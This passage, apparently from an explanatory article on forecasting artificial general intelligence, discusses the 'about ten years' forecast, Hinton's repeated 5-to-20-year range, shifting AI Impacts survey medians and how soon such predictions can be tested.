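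Ten years is also a convenient forecast because it is close enough to matter but far enough away that forecasters don't have to explain what steps come next year. Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever's former supervisor, said in 2023 that he expected AI to surpass people in 5 to 20 years, and he gave the same range in 2024 and 2025. He probably meant that it would happen fairly soon and that he was unsure when, although read literally, his forecast slipped by a year each year.

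Suppose that 50 percent of experts would say "about ten years" if AGI were less than 15 years away, and 40 percent would say it if AGI were much further off. Hearing one expert say it would then multiply the odds that AGI is less than 15 years away by 50/40, or 1.25. Someone who started at 30 percent should move to about 35 percent. These figures are invented, but the historical record suggests that the second percentage can't be far below the first, so a ten-year estimate on its own is only weak evidence that AGI is near.

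In the AI Impacts surveys, AI researchers' median forecast for when machines would do every task better than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The forecast went from 45 years away to about 18 in a little over eight years, so researchers weren't always putting human-level AI the same distance away. If they had been, the date would have moved a year later each year. They may have overreacted to ChatGPT, and they had clearly underreacted to what led up to it.

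Forecasts also differ in how soon they can be tested. Sutskever's range can't fail until the end of 2045, and by then few people will remember exactly what he said. The claim that a company will probably have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 can be tested in about a year. Reed told Transformer that missing data would slow even the automation of AI research, because so much of what researchers know is in their heads or depends on studies nobody has run. If he is right, the 2027 forecast should be among the first to fail.
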